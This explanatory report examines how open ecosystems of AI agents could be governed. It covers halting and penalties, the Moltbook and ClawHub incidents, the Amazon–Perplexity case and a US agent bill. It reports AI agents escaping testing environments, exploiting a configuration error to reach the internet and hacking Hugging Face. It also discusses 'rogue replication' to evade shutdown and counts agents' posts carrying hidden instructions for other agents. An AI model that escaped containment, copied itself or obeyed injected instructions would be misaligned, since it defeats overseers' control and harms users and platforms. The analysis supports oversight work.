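Even a good test can become outdated, because deploying agents changes their environment. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its evaluation in a marketplace with a handful of other booking agents. Six months later, it competes for scarce slots with dozens of agents from many providers, response times are shorter, and the other agents have adapted their strategies. The original score no longer reflects the conditions in which the agent operates.

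The operator of a closed system decides when it changes and can test it again before each release. In an open ecosystem, a deployer may learn of a change only after its agent has encountered it. Reid and colleagues suggest updating evaluations regularly and comparing an agent with its own earlier behaviour. This comparison can show that the agent's behaviour has changed, but not whether behaviour that was previously safe is still safe among new counterparties.

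A deployer also cannot put other companies' agents into its own test environment. It can build plausible substitutes, but the results depend on how well it guesses. Tests can show that another company's agent has a capability, but no practical number of them can rule one out if the company is trying to hide it. The remaining option is for the deployer to assume a capable, hostile counterparty and test whether its own agent withstands it.

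### Stopping

A single operator can have direct control over the models it runs. OpenAI, for example, can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt the job, according to its November 2026 statement *Managing frontier AI risk*. The system that does this is connected to every job that runs a model on the company's research infrastructure, and output also stops if the system itself goes down (OpenAI, *Control Room*, 2026).

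The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to intervene and exclude the time it takes to notice a problem. A fast halt also does not guarantee containment. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI did not claim that its isolated environments were impossible to breach. Still, it could see what was running, owned the machines and could stop them without anyone's permission.

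No one could shut down an open population of agents with a single order, because the agents run on machines that belong to many owners. Suppose a poisoned tool is spreading through three registries and a marketplace. Each operator can remove the tool from its own service, but it stays available until they have all done so.

Reid and colleagues point out that other fields already have the parts of a joint response. Stock exchanges suspend trading in a crisis, software registries withdraw bad releases, and emergency teams coordinate the response to cyberattacks. Operators of agent infrastructure have no forum for agreeing on a joint halt, and it is unclear what legal protection they would have if they carried one out. A marketplace that froze all agent purchases because of a false alarm might face claims from every merchant that lost sales.

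However, a halt can be useful even if it doesn't reach every agent. Most agents depend on services run by someone else, such as a model provider or a payment company, and some of these providers can still refuse to serve them.

The hardest agents to stop would run on infrastructure that has no operator either. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes "sovereign" agents, which keep their cryptographic keys in a sealed part of a processor and run on decentralised networks. Even the deployer cannot inspect such an agent or sign in its place. These agents rely on public blockchains, which are designed to resist intervention. In 2016, halting a single contract called The DAO required a contested change to the entire network it ran on. Such a halt is difficult, but enough participants acting together can impose one.

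Self-copying agents are the extreme case. Reid and colleagues use "rogue replication" to describe an agent that copies itself, obtains computing power and evades shutdown, so that it outlives the task it was deployed for. The deployer may believe the agent is shut down while copies keep running, and no one else can order all the copies to stop. Deployers can reduce the risk in advance by capping the number of copies, computing resources and total spending, or by using a less capable model. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) calls agents that finance and extend their own operation a "near-term possibility". This is a forecast about what existing components could do together, so it is weak evidence about how hard such agents would be to stop.

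### How a refused agent can return

Suppose a model provider closes an operator's account because the operator's agent has cheated customers. The operator can switch to an open-weight model, which the developer cannot recall once people have downloaded it. If a cloud company then refuses to host the agent, the operator can run it on their own computers. If a court orders the operator to stop, they can try to continue from a country where the order has no force.

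The last option matters because users already run agents in many places. Ruan cites a count that found publicly exposed OpenClaw installations in 82 countries. Some decentralised networks also sell computing power to anyone "without an account, a company, or a jurisdiction consenting", as *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) puts it.

Each time Y moves, it may have to buy hardware, accept a weaker model, find a new way to receive payments and win back customers who no longer recognise it. These difficulties could deter a business that depends on repeat sales, but they matter much less to a fraudster who needs only one sale, or to someone who can automate the move.

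### Penalties

A company can dismiss an employee who misuses an agent, and a marketplace can withhold a seller's earnings. These threats work because the person or firm has something to lose and can't easily take on a new identity. But Reid and colleagues note that agents have transient identities and that dismissal and liability do not deter them, so a penalty has to reach whoever is behind the agent.

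Laws are easier to enforce against one known company than against many unknown owners. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from testing environments, EconoTimes reported. The state knew whom to sue and where. If 80 self-hosted agents with unknown owners in a dozen countries had caused the same incidents, the state would first have had to find the owners, and many might have been outside its courts' jurisdiction. Ruan found that some provisions of existing AI governance frameworks assume a single jurisdiction or a fixed human principal.

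Even when the many parties that contributed to a harm have been identified, responsibility may be spread so widely among them that it is hard to assign. Tomašev and colleagues refer to this as the "problem of many hands", and they conclude that central oversight of large multi-agent systems "may not be possible".

A marketplace could penalise agents it cannot identify by requiring a deposit and keeping it if they cheat. If cheating brings in €50 and the marketplace detects one case in ten, the expected loss exceeds the gain once the deposit is above €500. But honest newcomers would have to put up the same deposit, cheats could move to a marketplace that does not require one, and agents that cause harm without cheating would keep their deposits.

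### Is control impossible, or only partial and costly?

Some of these arguments rule out complete control by a central party. Nobody can test every combination of components in a large registry, and testing components separately cannot guarantee that they are safe together. Nobody can currently halt every agent either.

They do not show that control of any kind is impossible. That would require showing that no mix of refusals, limits and penalties reduces harm by much, and the retry example from the previous section suggests otherwise. If one of the four layers of software stops retrying, the maximum falls from 81 database reads to 27, even if the other three change nothing.

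The more pessimistic sources also claim less than they may seem to. Tomašev and colleagues write about a future, large-scale network of agents and propose ways to govern it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe threats that multi-agent systems make possible but that are "not yet widely observed in practice". The two papers on agents that outlive their owners are speculative design. The arguments therefore support the weaker claim that control in an open ecosystem is partial and difficult.

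How well central control works depends heavily on which agents stay outside it. Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence: market design, safety of the individual agents, monitoring and regulation. If each layer misses 30% of harmful acts and the layers fail independently, together they miss only 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. But if 20% of harmful acts come from agents that none of the layers covers, the share that gets through rises to about 21%. A fifth layer of the same quality would lower that only to about 20%, so bringing more agents under the existing layers would achieve far more.

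Voluntary measures are likely to work better against accidents than against deliberate abuse. A company has a reason to adopt a retry limit if it doesn't want to overload its suppliers, but a publisher that sells places in its rankings has an incentive to avoid any registry that checks those rankings.

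## What happened in the first large open agent networks?

Open participation was first tried on a large scale in early 2026, in three linked projects: the personal agent OpenClaw, its skill registry ClawHub and the social network Moltbook. Moltbook is modelled on Reddit, but agents post and humans are only supposed to read. Within days of Moltbook's launch, attackers had uploaded hundreds of malicious skills to ClawHub, Moltbook had exposed its users' credentials, and its agents seemed to be founding a religion and writing manifestos against humanity. The security failures are well documented, but there is much less evidence that the agents were acting as a society.

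### November 2025 to February 2026

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, began OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project built around WhatsApp, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026). It was first called ClawdBot, then became Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and OpenClaw on 30 January. Owners typically let the agent read files, run programs and use their online accounts. A timer called the heartbeat wakes it regularly to work through a checklist without a prompt.

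*ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill on ClawHub, which posed as a trading bot, to 27 January. Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook the next day and said that AI had written all of its code. To join, an agent installed a Moltbook skill with instructions to keep fetching and following an instruction file from Moltbook's server.

On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills to ClawHub. That evening, the security company Wiz warned Moltbook that anyone on the internet could read its database (Wiz, *Hacking Moltbook*). Another company, Koi Security, made the ClawHub campaign public on 1 February. Around the same time, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours. When it came back on 3 February, every owner had to reconnect their agent. OpenClaw announced the manual removal of the malicious skills in a security notice that day, but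 Antiy found 60 of them still available on 5 February.

### 1.5 million agents and 17,000 owners

Moltbook's database held access tokens for 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses, and private messages in which some agents had shared credentials for other services. An attacker with an agent's token could post as that agent. Anyone could also rewrite existing posts, which thousands of agents might then read. Moltbook closed the last security gap about three hours after Wiz reported the first.

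The same database linked the 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. The typical owner may have had fewer, because Moltbook did not limit registrations and a few owners could have used a short program to create most of the accounts. Moltbook also had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI. Gal Nagli of Wiz concluded, in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted, that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The ownership records support the claim that people ran fleets of accounts, but they don't show how many posts a person wrote or prompted.

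A later count seems to contradict the ratio, but it covers a different group. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found 106,916 accounts on the social network X linked to Moltbook agents, and all but eight controlled exactly one agent. Wiz counted every registration up to 31 January, including agents that never posted, while Zerhoudi and colleagues collected public profiles until 9 March, and only some of these named an owner on X. The later study's data can't establish its conclusion that there were no bot farms. Of the X accounts, 71% had neither a picture nor a description, and the median account had no followers, so one person could have opened many of them.

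Registration counts are also a poor measure of activity. *The Governance Gap That Moltbook Reveals and OpenAI Just Made Urgent* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that more than 2.8 million agents had signed up by late February. Zerhoudi and colleagues found posts from only 120,811 agents between 27 January and 9 March. Most active agents soon stopped taking part. Of those with at least five posts or comments, 92.7% had stopped more than two days before the study ended.

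### How 1,184 malicious skills got into ClawHub

Anyone whose account on GitHub, a code-sharing site, was at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub. By 5 February, Antiy had counted 1,184 malicious skills from 12 accounts, two of which had published 1,067. The count includes skills that ClawHub had already removed, so it is much higher than Koi Security's first count of 341, which Underhill (2026) reported on 3 February in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*. ClawHub had 3,498 skills left after the main clean-up. The security research group Unit 42 cites a separate analysis that found about 17% of early skills were malicious.

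Many of these skills came with instructions that falsely presented another program as a prerequisite, and that program stole passwords or cryptocurrency. Other skills gave the attacker remote access or copied credentials directly. Malware of this kind is much older than AI agents, but an agent's broad permissions make it more dangerous, because a malicious skill can act through accounts the agent is already logged into. The 60 skills that were still available had been downloaded 14,285 times in total, but nobody knows how many of those downloads led to a theft.

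Steinberger responded by adding a reporting button. Once three different users report a skill, ClawHub hides it automatically. Antiy considered this necessary but far from sufficient without automated checks and a dedicated response team. One person with three accounts could also use the rule to hide a competitor's legitimate skill. ClawHub could have removed 90% of the known malicious skills by banning two accounts, but their owners could have returned a week later under new names.

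### Did the agents enforce norms?

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, asked whether agents police one another when nobody moderates them. They studied 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from 14,490 agents. They found language that prompts action, such as "run", "must" or "how to", in 18.4% of the posts. They sorted the comments by keyword, counting phrases like "unsafe" or "don't do this" as norm enforcement. Such warnings made up a larger share of the replies to posts with instructions than of the replies to other posts, but most replies to both kinds were neutral.

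This is weak evidence of a norm. The word "use" is enough to mark a post as an instruction, so the method doesn't separate risky advice from harmless advice. Manik and Wang show the difference in a chart without stating its size, and acknowledge that they could not see whether any agent followed an instruction. More importantly, developers train language models to caution people against unsafe actions, so an agent might give the same warning even if it had never met another agent. To show that a norm had emerged on Moltbook, researchers would have to compare its agents with the same agents working alone.

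*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence, from 148,335 agents and about a million posts in Moltbook's first month. In February, posts for a token-trading scheme flooded the site, making up 96% of all posts on 9 February and 57% over the whole month. In communities devoted to other subjects, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed the scheme, of which 305 complained about it. Some complaints came from communities that the spam had not reached. These agents were objecting to how others used the site, which is closer to enforcing a norm than warning about one risky command is. Still, there were only 305 complaints against almost 600,000 token posts, and a complaint does not remove a post. Agents also rarely used downvotes, which could have made the token posts less visible. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 19,340 downvotes on posts, against 3.2 million upvotes.

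### Most posts got no reply

Both sides of this dispute report similarly low levels of interaction between agents. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, which cover 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments, 59.6% of posts had no comments. In 85.6% of the threads with comments, no comment received a reply, and in 91.4% the original author never returned. When one agent commented on another's posts, the other commented on the first agent's posts in 3.3% of cases, compared with 22% to 60% for similar measures on human platforms. Feng and colleagues, who argue that norms did emerge, found that 65.6% of posts had no comments and that 2.9% of commenting relationships were mutual.

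Agents could still have influenced each other by reading without replying. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested this in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* by converting each agent's posts into numerical representations of their meaning and tracking how these changed. The site's average content settled quickly, but individual agents did not adapt to feedback or to the agents they had interacted with, and none gained lasting influence. Li and colleagues conclude that what an agent posts seems to depend on its underlying model or initial prompt.

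Feng and colleagues partly disagree. They found that agents, especially popular ones, posted more after their most upvoted post. But they measured this as the share of an agent's posts that came after its most upvoted one, which would also be high if agents tended to have their greatest success early, for instance because later posts faced more competition.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed the largest dataset, with more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Activity in it looked more like that of human communities, in that a few agents and posts attracted most of the activity and interest in a post faded over time. But these patterns can arise without agents understanding or adapting to each other. For example, a site that shows popular posts first can produce the same concentration even if every agent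 comments on whatever is at the top.

Later work mostly supports the sceptics. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) attributes the distinct language of Moltbook's communities to attraction, which suggests that agents with similar styles gathered together rather than learning from one another. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) reports that coherence and reciprocity are weaker on Moltbook than on Reddit. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) compares 174,458 agents with human groups, including conference visitors and Enron employees, and finds that interactions involving more than two parties at once collapse among the agents.

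*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a constructive, collaborative community in a much smaller sample of 3,050 posts. Its network figures make this doubtful. The average number of connections and the density imply roughly 380 agents, but the network splits into 366 groups whose members can reach each other in both directions, so nearly all of these groups must be single agents.

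### Instructions from one server, and from people

If agents barely influenced each other, something else must explain why so many behaved alike. One cause was the instruction file they fetched from Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues found six changes in archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and compared activity before and after each.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What happened afterwards |
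|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Agents check in every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Posts with at least one comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | First-day limits for new agents, including 3 posts and 20 comments | Average first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
| 14 February | Instruction not to promote cryptocurrency in the main community | Cryptocurrency posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
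| 25 February | A puzzle before a post becomes public, and looser rules on following others | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day, and the share of spam from 8.3% to 15.6% |
| About 1 March | A new checklist, with advice not to post merely because time has passed | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents respond to hard limits and ignore general advice until it becomes a step in their checklist. Their evidence is mixed. Large drops followed the changes of 14 February and 1 March, even though both changes were written instructions. New agents still averaged 3.57 posts on their first day after the limit of three came in, so some must have exceeded it. There was also no comparison group, and cryptocurrency posts would probably have become less common anyway, because the week before 14 February included the peak of the token spam. Even so, the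 repeated shifts make it likely that whoever edited these files could change the behaviour of thousands of privately owned agents within days.

People were another cause. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) tried to separate agents that ran on their own from those that people prompted, by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between each agent's posts by the average gap. A low score means regular posting, as expected from the heartbeat. By this measure, of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous (below 0.5) and 54.8% were human-influenced (above 1.0). After the shutdown, when owners had to reconnect their agents, irregular posters made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall, which is consistent with their owners paying closer attention.

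However, the heartbeat changed during the study. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for eight days and then every half-hour for six days would score about 1.2, and the method would classify it as human-influenced even if no one had intervened. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents they examined, but took it as a sign of automation because many of these agents acted in bursts less than a second apart. The 54.8% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of agents that people influenced.

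Other evidence casts more doubt on the famous episodes. Ning Li reports that a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several viral screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. Four accounts produced 32% of all comments before Moltbook intervened and 0.5% afterwards. Some agents may well have written about religion or consciousness unprompted, but nobody has shown that the viral episodes resulted from agents influencing one another.

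### Shared infrastructure without a society

De Mooy argues that agents' interactions on Moltbook caused harm even without genuine coordination, and that evaluating each agent separately would not have revealed the problem. The second point is right, because even a safe agent would have lost its token when Moltbook left its database open. But the best-documented harms did not depend on interaction between agents. One missing set of access rules exposed every account, and the owners of a dozen accounts uploaded the malicious skills. The damage spread widely because so many agents relied on the same site and registry.

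Interaction could have made things worse, since agents read each other's posts and a post can contain hidden instructions. Weidener and colleagues cite a risk assessment that found 506 attempts to instruct other agents this way in about 22,600 posts and comments from Moltbook's first three days. The count doesn't show whether any agent obeyed. Ruan cites one study that did find signs of cooperation, including agents that specialised in different roles, but their joint attempts at tasks succeeded only 6.7% of the time.

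These findings are consistent with the laboratory experiments in which groups of agents developed shared conventions. The naming game rewarded agents for matching, whereas Moltbook offered no reward for agreement, and most posts there led to no exchange. Zerhoudi and colleagues add that Moltbook's agents kept no memory between visits, although OpenClaw can store one. Moltbook shows that putting a very large number of agents on one site is not enough to produce collective behaviour, but not what would happen if those agents had lasting memories and a reason to cooperate.

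OpenClaw has since moved some way in that direction. It had more than two million monthly users by March 2026, according to Ruan. Steinberger had joined OpenAI by then, and Meta later bought Moltbook. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reported in September that version 2.0 changed memory, skills and security and added collaboration features. The documentation for OpenClaw's October release, *v2026.10.1* (2026), has pages on identity, roles and written policies for agents, but people who run OpenClaw at home decide whether to use them. Most of the large studies of Moltbook cover only January to March 2026, so they provide little evidence about how newer agents behave there.

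## Which companies and states can still block agents?

Anyone can put an agent into an open ecosystem, but few agents can do much without services that other companies run. Most depend on a company for their model. To buy something, an agent also needs a payment service that will process the order and a shop that will accept it. Any of these companies can refuse, so each can constrain agents even though nobody appointed it to govern them. This is the main reason to think open ecosystems may be governable.

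A refusal works best when the company can recognise the agent and the agent cannot easily replace the service. Few services meet both conditions.

### What each service can see and refuse

| Service | What it can see | What it can refuse | How an excluded agent could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Everything the agent sends to the model, and the model's replies | Single requests or a whole account | A rival provider, a new account or an open-weight model |
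| Cloud host | Who pays for the machine, how hard it works and which addresses it contacts | To run the machine | Another host or the owner's own computer |
| Registry | Who publishes a tool or agent, and how often others download it | To list it | A new account, another registry or a direct link |
| Payment network | The payer, the merchant and the amount, and sometimes that an agent made the purchase | The payment | Another payment method, or the user's card without any sign that an agent is using it |
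| Large website | Every request to the site, and the account behind it | Pages, logins and orders | The user's own browser, or another site if one will do |
| Domain or network operator | Names, addresses and the volume of traffic, but usually not encrypted content | To direct or carry traffic | A new name or address, or a route through another network |

A model provider sees the most of what an agent is doing, because the agent has to send the model everything it needs a response to. The provider also serves agents with many different owners, so it could notice thousands of them making the same mistake at once, when none of their deployers could. But it sees only its own customers' agents, so if X's assistant runs on one company's model and Y's agent on another's, each provider sees only part of the washing machine purchase.

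Model providers are also fairly easy to replace. Payment networks and large websites are harder to replace because they control something the user wants. An agent looking for a cheap washing machine can try another shop, but one returning a machine bought from Amazon has to go through Amazon.

Domain operators have less power over agents than over websites. A shopping assistant that only sends requests needs no domain name, and public agent cards are rare, which suggests that few agents have a public address that an operator could disable. A domain operator could do more by cutting off a registry that many agents use.

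A state can order any company within its jurisdiction to refuse service to agents. The order can affect agents far beyond the state's borders if the company is a card network that merchants everywhere accept, but it may achieve very little if the company is one cloud host among hundreds. A state can also require a company to serve agents that it would rather refuse.

The right to refuse an agent doesn't guarantee that it stays out. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, announced that a swarm of agents had hacked into part of its production systems. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the agents belonged to OpenAI and had escaped from a testing environment. The evaluation group METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had carried out the attack.

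### OpenClaw's name and Moltbook's owner

When OpenClaw was still named ClawdBot, Anthropic sent its creator, Peter Steinberger, a legal letter. According to De Mooy, it gave him days to rename the project and cut any association with Anthropic's model, Claude, or face legal action. Anthropic also refused to let the old web addresses redirect to the renamed project. Steinberger complied, and people kept using the agent. De Mooy concludes that the project was renamed but not contained.

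Anthropic got the name changed, but this is a poor test of what a model provider can do, because a trademark gives its owner power only over a name. Anthropic could also have refused requests from OpenClaw agents that ran on Claude. That would have stopped those agents until their owners switched to another model, but Anthropic could not have withdrawn code that people had already downloaded. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February 2026, but this didn't create a way to shut down all the copies either, because they still ran on their owners' computers.

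Moltbook had a single operator with much more power. The operator could delete posts, close accounts and change agents' behaviour by editing Moltbook's instruction files. Moltbook also depended on X. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, owners had to confirm each agent by email and with a post on X to register it. X could therefore have made registration much harder by removing those posts.

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 and gained control of the site's instruction files. The agents' owners had no say in the sale, though each could remove the Moltbook skill. Meta could close the site, but the agents would still be running on their owners' machines and could meet elsewhere.

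### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon is a better test of a large website's power, because many users want to shop there in particular. Its dispute with the AI search company Perplexity began in November 2024, when a Perplexity tool placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, according to Amazon's court filing as reported by Retail Insight Network. Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the store until the companies reached terms, according to a letter Amazon wrote on 31 October 2025 (Amazon, 2025). In August 2025, Amazon detected a new Perplexity agent, the Comet browser's assistant, shopping in customers' accounts. Amazon alleges that Perplexity then released new versions of Comet to avoid detection.

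Websites have two simple ways to turn away automated visitors, and both depend on the visitor's cooperation. One is robots.txt, a file that lists which programs should keep out. Amazon used it against two OpenAI programs, but EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that the file isn't legally binding and the programs can ignore it. The other is the user-agent string, a line of text that a program uses to identify itself. Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block its assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

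Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order barring the assistant from Amazon while the case continued. The court reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access, and that its customers' permission didn't change this.

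On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, overturned the injunction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains why the assistant's design mattered. When a user gives it a task, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the user's computer carries them out, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claim.

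The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider how the law applies to such agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). But the ruling is narrow, as it was a preliminary assessment of Amazon's chances of winning and covers only the two hacking laws. The court also left room for a different result if an agent has more autonomy or its developer's servers contact the website directly. Amazon asked the court to reconsider, and it refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

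Amazon then turned to contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. This could matter a great deal because the August ruling depended on what those servers do. The case had not reached a final judgment by 21 September.

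The ruling didn't oblige Amazon to admit any agent. On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Users who sent Muse to the store saw a message that access by an unauthorised agent violated Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon told reporters that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, but Amazon evidently recognised it anyway. A large website can therefore block an agent by technical means even when it can't rely on hacking law, although the agent's developer can try to disguise the next version.

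The ruling may also make agents harder to recognise, because developers now have a legal reason to route an agent's requests through the user's own computer, where they look most like the user's. Developers lose no control over the agent by doing this. Perplexity, for example, receives screenshots while the assistant in Comet works and can stop it by withholding instructions. The company that runs such an agent is best placed to control it, but also has the most to gain from letting it continue.

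### A bill that would force platforms to admit agents

Some lawmakers worry more about large platforms keeping agents out. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft released on 29 June, would give Americans the right to choose an agent to act for them on any platform with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. The definition covers shops, social media, personal finance and AI services. The draft would impose these duties on agents:

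- Protect the user's data, and use it only to provide the service the user asked for.
- Do nothing that benefits the agent at the user's expense, causes the user foreseeable harm or goes against the user's instructions or reasonable expectations.
- Act with the care and skill of a prudent person.
- Keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request.
- Pass the user's authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission, and only if that agent has the same duties.

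Users could not waive these duties, and a company that offers agents would have to take reasonable measures to make them comply. Platforms would have duties too:

- Maintain an interface through which agents can do what their users could do, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.
- Offer competing agents access equivalent to what the platform's own agent gets.
- Keep fees and usage limits in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access.
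- Publish security standards through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.
- If an agent fails those standards, report the refusal to the FTC, explain it to the agent's provider and allow time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days.

The provider could appeal to the FTC, which could restore access if the refusal was arbitrary or the platform's evidence did not support it. A platform could still refuse agents from unregistered providers, agents that repeatedly facilitate fraud, and agents whose users have withdrawn consent. Warner introduced the bill in the Senate on 21 July as S. 5051. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it kept the duties on both sides and the FTC register, and went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

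The draft does little to constrain collective behaviour, because the agents' duties protect their own users. If ten thousand registered agents all switch seller within a minute, as their users want, none has broken a duty. The most useful provision for such cases lets a platform set thresholds for the frequency and volume of an agent's requests and charge for use above them. X would then have to pay for excessive retries, at least when the seller is a large platform.

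The rule on passing on authority would affect the chain of X, Y and Z more directly. X's assistant would need the user's specific permission to let Y's agent place an order on a large platform, and Y's agent would have to accept the same duties. Asking Y's agent only to compare prices might not count as passing on authority.

A bill meant to open platforms would also give the FTC a new way to block agents. Providers would have to register with the FTC before their agents could use the platforms' official interfaces. The FTC could remove a provider from the register for breaking the rules, which could shut it out of every large platform's official interface at once. Under the draft, even someone who runs an agent at home for their own use would have to register as a provider.

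In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) doubts that the FTC is independent enough for this role, because the Supreme Court has upheld the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. Goodman also notes that the technology to verify an agent's loyalty to its user doesn't exist yet, and that the EU has struggled to enforce its rules on opening up large platforms.

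Davis Wright Tremaine also points out that the bill doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and act as the user. Comet works this way. An agent that a platform refuses at the official interface could try to get in through the browser instead, and the bill would not settle whether the platform has to allow it.

### The costs of relying on these companies

A company that can block agents may use that power against its competitors. Amazon has its own shopping agents. It put one, Alexa for Shopping, into its search bar in May 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push*, 2026). Another works inside Amazon's app and can buy from other retailers (PYMNTS, *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand*). Outside agents also threaten Amazon's advertising revenue, according to EMARKETER. The analyst Scot Wingo told Modern Retail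 (2025) that Amazon "doesn't want to just be the back end of the internet".

Amazon says agents should operate openly and respect a business's decision about whether to deal with them. It also says Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details, though Meta says Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. These concerns may be sincere even if the block also helps Amazon's business, and the block alone doesn't show which motive mattered more. The Ninth Circuit was unconvinced by the security concerns Amazon raised about Comet, and wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Meta also has interests on both sides, because it wants Muse to enter Amazon's store and owns a site where it can exclude other people's agents.

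Even a company with no competing product will refuse some honest agents by mistake. Suppose a payment network handles 10 million agent purchases a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its filter catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly refuses only one honest purchase in 1,000. Each day it stops 900 frauds and 9,999 honest purchases, so about 92% of its refusals are errors. One wrong refusal is only a nuisance to a shopper who can try again, but a small company could lose its business if the network blocked its agent. Without a right of appeal, the company might never learn why. Warner's draft would require an explanation and allow an appeal, but only for agents on large platforms. A platform could still keep an agent out while the agent's provider fixed the problem, and the appeal provision sets no deadline for the FTC's decision.

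Blocking can also push people towards agents that nobody else can monitor. If a banned operator moves to an open-weight model on their own machine, no model provider sees the requests. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models come from Chinese developers and are only some months behind the strongest public models, so they are probably more capable than the model Comet was using to shop on Amazon in August 2025. They are likely good enough for most shopping, spam and routine fraud, but an operator who needs the best model would have to accept a less capable one.

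Whether banning abusive customers does more harm than monitoring them depends on how many switch to other models and how much weaker those models are. Suppose 100 abusive agents each cause one unit of harm. If the model provider keeps them as customers and blocks their worst requests, total harm might fall from 100 to 60. If it bans them and half move to open-weight models that make them 80% as harmful, the total falls to 40. If 90% move, the total is 72, which is worse than with monitoring. The break-even point in this example is 75%, and it would fall to 60% if open-weight models caught up completely. As the gap narrows, model providers will have a stronger case for monitoring and restricting suspicious customers, and for banning only those who would cause serious harm even under supervision.

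Some companies can still block an agent after it moves to an open-weight model. The largest of these models need more computing power than most people have at home, so many operators would have to rent machines from a cloud host, which could also refuse them. An agent that runs entirely on its owner's computer still needs a shop to accept its order and a way to pay.

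## What can identity and interface standards constrain?

To refuse an agent, a company must first recognise it. Amazon recognised Muse, but developers can disguise their agents. Under a shared identity standard, an agent would carry proof of who is responsible for it. A website, registry or other agent could check this proof even if it had never dealt with that agent before.

Identity and interface standards work well for agents whose owners want to be recognised, and related standards can limit what an agent may do with someone else's authority. But no standard can make an owner take part, and none does much about harm that arises while every agent stays within its permissions.

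### How an agent could prove who answers for it

The proof relies on digital signatures. An agent's owner creates two linked keys, a private one that signs messages and a public one that anyone can use to check the signatures. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show who the holder is, so somebody else has to vouch for that. In the washing machine example, Y could prove that it answers for its comparison agent in five steps:

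1. Y applies to an issuer, such as a firm that verifies businesses. The issuer looks Y up in the company register and confirms that the applicant may act for Y.
2. The issuer signs a credential, a short statement that a particular public key belongs to an agent for which Y answers. The credential has an expiry date.
3. X's assistant contacts Y's agent and sends it a random number. The agent returns the credential together with the number, which it signs with its private key. Without this signature, anyone who had copied the credential could use it.
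4. X's assistant checks both signatures and the expiry date, and looks up whether X accepts this issuer.
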